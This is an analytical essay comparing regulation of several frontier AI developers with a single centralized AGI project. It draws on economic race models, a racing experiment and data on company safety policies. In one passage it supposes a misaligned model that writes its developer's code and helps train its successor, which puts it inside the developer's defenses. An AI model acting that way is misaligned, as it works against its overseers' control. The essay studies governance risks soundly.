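# Can Regulation of Many AI Developers Replace a Single Centralized AI Project?

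## What are the two alternatives, and which problems must they solve?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few competing companies train them, and each decides largely for itself how fast to move, how much to test and what to release. Several of these companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Some critics think this is too dangerous and want governments to let only one organization develop frontier AI. Others would keep several developers and hold them all to common rules.

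### One project or several

Under a single project, only one organization may develop the most capable AI. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the researchers Davidson and Hadshar say this could happen by merging all the existing projects or by shutting down all but the leader. In the discussion under the essay, they narrowed the definition of centralized development to cases where only one project does the pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of building a model. Strict safety rules for several developers therefore don't count as centralization. Forethought, a research group, judged centralization probably harmful on balance, with great uncertainty.

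A centralized project could belong to one country, an alliance or the whole world. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines the national form, with the US government in direct control. The government might not need to outlaw rivals, because if the project monopolized the necessary computing power, they would have none to train with. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher describe a more aggressive version, in which the United States races ahead and then uses its lead to control AI development everywhere. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors a worldwide halt, and they consider this plan extremely dangerous.

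The allied form has fairly detailed blueprints. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a US-led partnership of governments and companies that would begin as a pilot and later absorb the remaining projects. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modeled on Intelsat, the treaty organization for communications satellites. Nine founding countries would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough for ordinary decisions. Releasing a model's weights (its trained parameters) would need a two-thirds majority and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, so a single project need not be a government laboratory.

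The most far-reaching form of centralization is a worldwide project. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose allowing advanced AI development at only one highly secure facility in the world. They set aside whether states would agree to this. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a global project would come only after states had restricted everyone. One condition on which states might later relax the agreement is that they run a project jointly, while all other actors remain under the original limits.

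Regulated multipolar development means several independent frontier developers working under common, enforceable rules. The closest to a full proposal is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), which would leave AGI to companies that operate within a government-defined framework and sell shares to investors around the world. Bostrom allows for one such company or several and favors neither option. The version with several companies is close to the present situation, except that the framework of rules is still limited.

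In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Bostrom's survey of the field in June 2025 also included Meta, xAI and the start-up SSI. Moonshot and Alibaba are among the leading Chinese developers, and the best Chinese models with downloadable weights trail the leading American models by some months. All of these developers are companies, and as of mid-2025 Bostrom knew of no frontier project run by a national government or an international body. A single project of the kinds above would therefore have to start by displacing or absorbing private firms.

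### Why offense dominance favors a single project

A technology is offense-dominant when causing harm with it is cheaper or easier than preventing that harm. The idea comes from military studies, where the offense-defense balance is how much each side must invest to win, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains.

The main source of the argument from offense dominance to central control is Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. As an example, Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard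 could not have kept the secret for long, because other people would have worked it out and somebody would have published it. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have such bombs.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual and thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million. That would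 be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, and no threat of punishment would deter them. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim to have proved it.

A reader who replied to Davidson and Hadshar applied this reasoning to AI developers. If a single attacker can do irreparable harm, good behavior by everyone else does not make up for it, and each additional person or firm that holds the technology might misuse it, lose control of it or let it be stolen. The number of holders then matters more than their average quality. Limiting AGI to one closely guarded project is the most direct way to keep that number down.

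Bostrom's argument does not lead directly to a single AI project, however. His remedies are very effective preventive policing and strong global governance, and a monopoly on training AI provides neither unless someone also polices the people outside it. Not every use of AI favors attackers, either. Software that finds security flaws, for instance, helps defenders patch them as well as helping intruders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study that finds offense currently ahead in biosecurity, and it treats how to steer the balance between offense and defense as an open question.

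### What remains if defense is easier

Even if the optimists are right that defense generally takes fewer resources than attack, four problems of having many developers would remain. Bostrom's classification allows for them, since it separates disasters caused by destruction becoming easy from disasters caused by ordinary actors facing bad incentives.

Racing means developing faster, or with less safety work, than a developer would choose if it had no rivals. For example, a company may want two more months to test a new model but test for only two weeks, because its main competitor is about to launch and customers who leave may not return. Cheap defenses against hackers or bioterrorists would not give it the other six weeks. Researchers use formal race models to study how much safety developers give up this way, but the pressure exists whenever a developer has a rival and there is a reward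 for being early.

A coordination failure occurs when developers do not slow down together although each would prefer that to continuing. Two developers might both welcome a joint six-month pause, yet each carries on in case the other does, because neither can see into the other's data centers. Before the first nuclear test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations ruled it out. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1 percent chance, which ten more years of study could resolve. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not. The fire would be an accident rather than an attack, and they would risk it because nobody could commit both sides to stopping. More developers make the problem harder. Barnett and Scher count this among the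 dangers of letting capable systems spread, because when AI can help with AI research, more actors can work at the frontier, and a pause needs the consent of all of them.

A misalignment draw is one independent chance that a newly developed AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. If five companies each train a model with a 5 percent risk of misalignment, the probability that at least one model is misaligned is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. With one company and one model, it is 5 percent. Easier defense doesn't change these probabilities, but it does reduce the harm a bad draw can do. The reader who raised the argument against Davidson and Hadshar assumed that one bad draw could be catastrophic because attackers have the advantage in causing human extinction or loss of control. Someone replied in the same discussion that a misaligned system is less worrying among powerful aligned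 ones than when it has no equals. Even so, easier defense doesn't remove all of the danger, because a misaligned model that writes its developer's code and helps train its own successor is already inside the developer's defenses.

The last problem is unilateral release, in which one developer releases a model that most others would judge too dangerous to release. Suppose five developers have similar models that could substantially help someone design a pathogen. Four keep theirs behind filters, but the fifth thinks the fears are exaggerated and publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. Defense may well be cheaper than attack, but someone still has to pay for it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that an attacker who invests something will beat a defender who invests nothing. Because the least cautious developer determines the timing, hospitals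 and small firms that had planned for these threats next year would face them this year.

### Five instruments

Governments and developers have five main tools for dealing with these problems while several developers remain.

Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before it trains, uses or releases certain kinds of model. Belfield notes that regulators already approve rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments in advance, and suggests requiring approval for the largest training runs too, and again before release. Binding standards are duties that every developer must meet, such as minimum tests or protection against theft of model weights. A license can require compliance with these standards, but a law can also impose them directly and punish violations. Liability makes a developer pay for harm that its models cause, which gives it a financial reason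 to prevent that harm.

An information-sharing compact is an agreement among developers to tell one another about dangers, incidents and safety methods. International agreements bind states, which must then bind the developers on their territory. Belfield models one international agreement on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear sites, and another on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The second would bar countries without a certified system of AI regulation from importing advanced chips.

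A license, a standard or a treaty can require every developer to stop at the same point. Liability and information sharing change developers' incentives or knowledge, but each developer still decides whether to stop.

### A monopoly is a license cap of one

The two alternatives differ in degree, because a government that licenses frontier training must decide how many licenses to grant. It may grant one to every applicant that passes review, or only five, or only one. A legal monopoly is a licensing system with a cap of one. Like any licensing system, it needs a definition of the restricted activity, a way to detect people who do it without permission, and a way to stop them.

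Most of the proposals define the restricted activity by the amount of computation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

| Proposal | Who may train the most capable models | What holds back everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation (Belfield) | Any company whose training runs pass review | Loss of access to large numbers of advanced chips |
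| Central approval body (Davidson and Hadshar) | Several projects, each with approval for any big step up in capability | Refusal of approval |
| Allied project (Forethought) | The project, plus anyone it approves for a run above 10²⁷ FLOP | Exclusion from AI-related trade |
| Worldwide monopoly (Hausenloy and colleagues) | One facility | A ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with controls on cloud providers and chips |

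Forethought's draft treaty resembles a licensing law. It lets a member exceed the computing threshold if the project approves and inspectors can verify that the new model will not be able to automate AI research to a meaningful degree. The strict limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023 would already have covered existing products, since Belfield estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times that limit. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computation, a FLOP threshold will miss them, whether the authority has granted one license or ten.

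A cap of one changes enforcement. The authority has only one licensee to supervise, but it also has to keep out companies that a larger cap would admit, which already have the staff, chips and experience to train frontier models.

The critic who pressed the urn argument on Davidson and Hadshar also argued that regulation strict enough to work amounts to centralization, because it puts one body in charge of who trains which models, when and by what methods. Davidson and Hadshar replied that several developers under a common gatekeeper still differ from one project with sole control of an immensely powerful technology. Their reply seems right, because "centralization" can refer either to who decides whether to proceed or to who holds the models, the expertise and the profits. One body can make that decision while many developers hold the rest.

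That separation lets us test whether solving each of the four problems requires fewer developers or only a decision that binds all of them. One way to apply the test is to suppose that every developer obeys the best available common rule, and ask whether the danger still grows with the number of developers. If it does not, a rule can replace the monopoly, provided that somebody can enforce it. If it does, regulation has to limit the number of developers and begins to turn into the single project.

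Regulating all AI developers is difficult because some are abroad. A participant in the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's essay observed that the US government might be able to regulate a race between American companies but has no similar means of handling one between the United States and China. A national monopoly would have the same limitation, because it would combine every American developer into one project but leave Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba outside it.

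## Can common rules stop developers from racing?

A monopoly would end the race between developers by removing the rivals, while a common rule would keep the rivals but limit how fast each may go. Economists have built several models of AI races that allow a fairly direct comparison of the two remedies.

### Why rivals cut safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early and influential model of an AI race in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each firm has a level of capability, which is how fast it could build transformative AI if it took no precautions. Precautions slow a firm down. The firm that is fastest after taking its precautions wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of a disaster that destroys all the value of the technology. The model also includes "enmity", which is how much a firm minds a rival winning.

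For example, suppose that safety runs from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk), that each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit, and that both firms consider losing as bad as a disaster. The weaker firm will then take no precautions. If the stronger firm has a lead of 0.4, it can choose a safety level of just under 0.4 and still win, which leaves about a 60 percent chance of disaster. A closer race would be more dangerous, because the leader could give up less capability for safety and still win.

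*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms affects the race to AGI. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When more firms share the same pool of resources, each puts a larger part of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

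When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well stay in and try to win. This may also be why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while they keep building it. A rule that binds every company would relieve each of the pressure to keep pace.

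*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result using real options theory, which puts a value on the timing of an investment. It describes a "suicide region" in which competition leads firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible despite projected losses. Making the shared catastrophe larger does not restrain them, contrary to the logic of nuclear deterrence.

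Theoretical models differ on whether each additional rival increases the danger. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) analyzed players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. In the 2026 model, which Polborn developed with two other economists, more firms mean more risk. The models therefore support ending the race altogether, by rule or by monopoly, more strongly than they support cutting the number of developers from five to three.

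Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider milder remedies, each of which helps in some circumstances. Consolidation, which reduces the number of firms, works better if the remaining firms also get support. Below the critical number of firms, giving a firm more resources makes AGI safer as well as faster, but above that number it raises the risk. A firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly may lead its rivals to slow down too. A cautious public project could have the same effect while offering a safer route to AGI. All three remedies can leave several developers in business, but none sets a limit on speed.

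### What a month of delay is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares developers who race with developers who follow a common rule on speed. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI able to automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger before developers reach each new level of capability.

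A catastrophe at any developer wipes out every developer's future profits. If no catastrophe occurs, one developer wins a commercial prize, such as market leadership, and a developer that arrives early is more likely to win it.

Suppose N developers are moving at the same speed and one considers waiting another month. Let V be how much the total hazard would fall if they all waited. (Hazard here measures accumulated danger, and at low levels one percent of hazard is about one percentage point of probability.) Each developer creates 1/N of the hazard, so one that waits alone reduces it by only V/N.

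Waiting has two costs for that developer. Its profits come a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate, r. It also loses ground to its N − 1 rivals. Its chance of winning the prize was 1/N, and a month's delay lowers that chance by κ(N − 1)/N², where κ measures how much a month's lead matters. If π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, the developer loses a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected payoff. It therefore waits only if

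V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. With three developers, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent. A racing developer will therefore accept another month of delay only if a general delay would cut the hazard by at least about 8.3 percent.

Under a common rule, all the developers wait together. The hazard falls by the full V, and no developer gains or loses ground on the others, so the only cost is delayed profits. The condition becomes V ≥ r, which means V must be at least 0.25 percent. When developers race, the threshold is 33 times as high.

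Gan's formula describes two or more developers, but with N = 1 it also gives r. A monopoly and a binding common rule would therefore lead to the same pace in this model, though this is an inference from the formula and not a result Gan states. The pace is the same because a monopolist bears all of the hazard it creates and has no rival to lose the prize to, and a rule that moves everyone together has the same effect.

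While developers race, the hurdle rises with their number, from 5.0 percent with two developers to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Once a rule sets the pace, the hurdle is 0.25 percent however many developers there are. The danger from racing therefore doesn't grow with the number of developers if all of them obey the rule, so in principle regulation can replace the monopoly here.

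This equivalence has two limits. First, Gan's main results assume that the total hazard at a given pace is the same however many developers there are. If each additional developer adds its own hazard, a single project moving at the same pace would be safer. Second, Gan calculates the pace that maximizes the developers' joint profits, leaving out the losses that a catastrophe would cause everyone else. A government that counted those losses might want to go even slower, whether regulating ten companies or running one project.

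### What the rule achieves, and what falls short of it

Gan assumes that a race between three developers carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and calculates how other arrangements would compare.

| Arrangement in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
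| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers, with no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule that lowers the risk to 6 percent would nearly halt capability research. Developers would spend less than a thousandth of their computing power on it, and the takeoff would last more than four years longer. If governments would tolerate only one year of delay, the best common rule would achieve about two-fifths of the possible improvement, leaving a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. Merging three developers into two, with no limit on speed, would do nearly as well.

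Restraint by one developer achieves much less. If one of the three slows to the pace the full common rule would set, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction in risk is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single firm's commitment, but in Gan's model the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with the rest of their business, a little restraint by one developer makes the others speed up.

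A voluntary promise by all three developers to go slowly would not hold either, because each would gain by breaking it. At the slow pace, another month of delay is worth only 0.25 percent, far below the 8.3 percent at which a developer would choose to wait. However, Gan's developers each choose one speed for the whole period, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can respond to each other as they go.

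Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also falls short. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent. The developers cancel part of the benefit by racing harder, and put all their remaining computing power into capability research. With the same 25 percent safety share and a common pace, the chance would be 4 percent. Gan therefore expects the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed, to leave the race unchanged.

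This response is probably stronger in the model than it would be in reality. Developers in the model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, so they lose nothing by diverting computing power from customers, while a real company would lose sales. A license that required more testing but didn't limit the pace of development would still have the same weakness to some degree, because safer AI models make hurrying less risky. When Gan makes safety research more productive rather than increasing the amount of it, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

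Racing developers in the model hurry because they count only a third of the hazard they create and because they can win the prize by being early. Gan removes these reasons one at a time to see which matters more, and the answer depends on the order. Removing the reward for speed first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Making each developer count all of its own hazard first lowers the chance from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the reward for speed then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the reward for speed accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

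The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the hazard gives every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times the weight it should have. A policy that dealt with either incentive alone would therefore slow the race considerably, at least when the danger is this high.

### How much rests on assumptions

Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, and most of the inputs are assumptions. The three developers, the 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the discount rate, the size of the prize and the 50 percent of computing power that racing developers spend on capability research. Gan then chose the value of κ that makes 50 percent the equilibrium. That value implies that a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against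 a rival by 2.5, but nobody has measured this. The hurdle would therefore have to be 8.3 percent if developers raced at the assumed speed, but this figure is not evidence that they do.

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at racing speed. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent, which is still 6.9 times the hurdle under a common rule. The rule lowers the risk of catastrophe to about 4 percent. Removing the reward for speed now closes 69 percent of the gap if this change is made first and 20 percent if it is made second, or 44 percent on average. When catastrophe is less likely, the developers' neglect of the harm they do to one another becomes the larger part of the problem.

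The calibration fails below about 12 percent, because delay is then worth so little to a developer that it would spend more than half its computing power on capability research even if speed won no prize. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates below that threshold, at 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates do not assume a fast takeoff. Someone who accepts them can still believe that developers go too fast, but the prize would not explain why.

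The most important assumption is that developers learn how to make later systems safer while they wait. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research at the normal rate removes almost two-thirds of the hazard at every later stage. If it removed none, a delay would only prolong everyone's exposure to dangerous systems, and developers would not slow down either in a race or under a common rule. A speed limit would therefore help less if safety research makes little progress until the dangerous models exist. The same doubt applies to a single project, because its main advantage in a race is also that it can wait.

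The comparison between a rule and a monopoly is more reliable than any of the percentages because it follows from the structure of the payoffs, but it holds only for the developers that the rule or monopoly covers.

### Sharing every discovery

Gan finds that the race could slow even without a speed limit if every developer published its advances in capability immediately. They would all be working from the same frontier, so none could get ahead by hurrying. Each developer's research would also bring forward the common arrival date and raise the common hazard in the same proportion, so the developer would face the same trade-off as the whole industry. In the model, developers then slow to the pace of the common rule.

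Gan calls this open source in its ideal form. Developers would have to publish all their work immediately, because any delay would give the publisher a head start and any private research would give it a reason to speed up again. Releasing the weights of a finished model would not be enough if the developer kept the research behind its next model private. Each developer would be tempted to hold something back, so the arrangement would probably need its own common rule and someone to enforce it.

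Gan's model also leaves out much of what worries people about openness. It covers only catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, so it omits people who misuse published discoveries. It also omits foreign rivals, who could read the discoveries and keep their own work secret.

### How people behave in a race

Models of this kind assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them as rival companies.

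In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved the player one and a half steps and also paid more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the proportion of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player who finished behind faced no setback and kept the payments from each round.

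These payoffs create a dilemma. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and the maximum risk is 90 percent. Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each, compared with about 7 each if both always choose Unsafe. But a player who chooses Unsafe once, against a rival who never does, wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of losing everything.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no difference. Participants' general attitude to risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices either.

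They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions and found that the best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's last move. In a regression that also accounted for the players' positions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen it. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment better supports the idea that people match a rival's recklessness than the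 idea that falling behind makes them reckless.

Even the matching is a pattern the researchers found afterward rather than predicted. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have acted without one. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the catastrophe in the economic models hurts everyone. If developers do copy one another, though, a common rule that prevents the first unsafe step also prevents the responses to it.

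In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game, including versions with three to five players. Humans had chosen Unsafe in 56 percent of the first five rounds. The models ranged from 17 to 83 percent in two-player races, and adding competitors had no consistent effect on them. This is weak evidence about companies, since a model that the researchers examined closely could recall the rules almost perfectly but usually failed to work out how a move changed the state of the race. No one has yet used this game to test whether people become more reckless with four rivals than with one.

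### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The companies' own conduct is more direct evidence. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published policies on severe risks by December 2025. It found that eight of these policies included conditions for halting development, for example if a dangerous capability appeared before the company had safeguards for it.

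Such a promise is hard to keep when rivals continue. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that four of those eight companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. Anthropic replaced its commitment with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's policy lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behavior. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have expressed support for a pause in some form, but only if several well-resourced developers in different countries stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify.

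A company may adopt a competitor clause in good faith. If Gan's model is roughly right, a company that stops alone gives up much of its chance at the prize and gains only about a quarter of the safety that a general rule would provide. But when every developer has such a clause, the least careful developer that the others regard as a serious rival can give them all a reason to relax their standards. A binding rule would remove that reason if it also covered the careless developer.

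For the index's Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies' conduct on 37 indicators, using evidence collected until early June. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling highly advanced AI and research on the problem.

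These grades have limitations. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks, and its indicators include whether a company answered its survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company can therefore lose points for disagreeing with the institute or ignoring it. The experts relied mainly on public information, so they could not always distinguish poor safety from secrecy. A low grade also does not show that competition caused the problem.

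The three American companies with the strongest public models also have the three highest safety scores in the ranking. This fits badly with the simplest account of racing, in which the most reckless companies lead. One possible explanation, based on the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, is that a leader can give up part of its lead to take precautions. Competition may also sometimes reward safety.

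### Can competition raise safety?

Optimists think developers can race to the top. Customers prefer products that work reliably and don't leak their data, so a company that makes its models safer should win business, and its rivals will have to follow. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts this for many kinds of accident and predicts that fierce competition will bring considerable investment in safety. For instance, a company that sells coding agents has a reason to stop them from deleting its customers' files, and this kind of safety work is hard to separate from ordinary improvements in quality.

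The same paper argues that frontier developers neglect research into unlikely but catastrophic failures, and cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers have little influence here, partly because they cannot easily compare a 1 percent chance of catastrophe with a 2 percent chance, as they can compare how often two models make mistakes. A customer who pays extra for the more careful developer is also still exposed to a catastrophe caused by the cheaper one.

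The spread of safety policies is probably the best evidence for a race to the top. One company piloted such a policy in September 2023, sixteen promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had done so by the end of 2025. Companies may have imitated one another, but governments also contributed by organizing the summit, and they have since begun to require such policies by law. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

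Companies have copied some safety commitments from one another more widely than others. All twelve policies that METR examined include safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Only eight include conditions for halting development, and the leading companies have retreated from that commitment. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that clauses tied to competitors encourage a race to the bottom. A fairer reading is that competition can spread precautions that take little time but works against those that would make a developer lose its lead.

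A common rule on pace would deal with the precautions that slow development, while still letting developers compete to sell the most reliable model at whatever level of capability the rule allowed. A single project would have no competitor pushing it to improve.

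## Can rival developers slow down together?

Only a government can impose a common rule on speed, but developers might agree among themselves to slow down. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both favored a pause if every competitor joined, but Amodei thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination would be hard when both sides want it.

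### Temptation or doubt

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by breaking an agreement even if its rival keeps it. In an assurance game, a developer would rather keep the agreement as long as its rival does, but can't be sure the rival will. The payoffs below are invented, and only one number differs between the two games.

| What happens | Payoff to a developer in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to a developer in an assurance game |
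|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| It races while its rival slows down | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It slows down while its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both developers race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down. In the assurance game, racing past a slower rival is worth only 2, perhaps because the added danger outweighs the lead. If p is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A developer should therefore slow down, even if nobody would punish it for racing, when it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

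Gan's model is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer would gain by breaking a joint promise. The Davos answers describe an assurance game, but they are weak evidence that the companies are in one. In both columns, developers prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race, so even a company that planned to cheat would speak well of a joint pause.

### When two firms can pace themselves

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out which situation two profit-seeking firms would face. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and sees what the other has done. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time once the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety research can handle, but not before.

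Racing means going at full speed forever. Pacing means that two firms that are level with each other advance together at speed g, exactly as fast as safety allows. Each is an equilibrium if neither firm would gain by changing only its own strategy.

A firm's profits grow at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed and shrink at rate β when its rival's does, where α > β. Each firm's profits grow at α − β when both race and at g(α − β) when both pace, so racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate compared with pacing. Let λ be the hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time, and suppose for simplicity that it is constant beyond the safe line.

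If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the benefit of extra growth to the firms outweighs the harm from the danger, and they cannot sustain permanent pacing. If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, permanent racing and permanent pacing are both equilibria. If λ is above (1 − g)α, which is the growth a firm gives up by slowing from full speed to g while its rival keeps racing, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not. A firm in the lead would then gain by keeping to the safe line for a while, even if its rival never slowed down.

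In one of the paper's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2, β is 1 and λ is 0.9, which lies between cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. With a discount rate of 3, two level firms that pace forever each get 0.400 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.345 if both race. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, and speeds up again once the rival has caught up, it gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had never slowed down. This is an assurance game, in which the same two firms facing the same danger may pace or race depending on what each expects the other to do.

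Pacing is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, firms are more patient and safety research is faster. Faster safety research helps because firms give up less growth by staying within the safe limit. But a leader that is far beyond the safe limit will keep racing, because safety research would take too long to catch up and the leader's existing models would remain dangerous in the meantime. Developers that could pace themselves now may therefore be unable to do so after another year of racing.

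As in Gan's model, the firms ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, so at some levels of danger both prefer to race even though others would want them to slow down.

### Models that rivals cannot see

In the middle range, the two firms keep to a safe pace because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will race too. This threat is weaker if a firm can keep its best models to itself. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that secretly goes at full speed builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead during the race that follows.

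With the numbers above, their formula puts the value of cheating at 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L). This is 0.345 with no lag (L = 0) and exceeds the 0.400 from pacing once L passes about 0.61 units of time. The firms can therefore pace themselves only if they see each other's work sooner than that. The time unit is arbitrary, so the result doesn't translate into months. Pacing fails however short the lag is when the danger is below the lower cutoff, and it can survive any lag when the danger is above the higher one.

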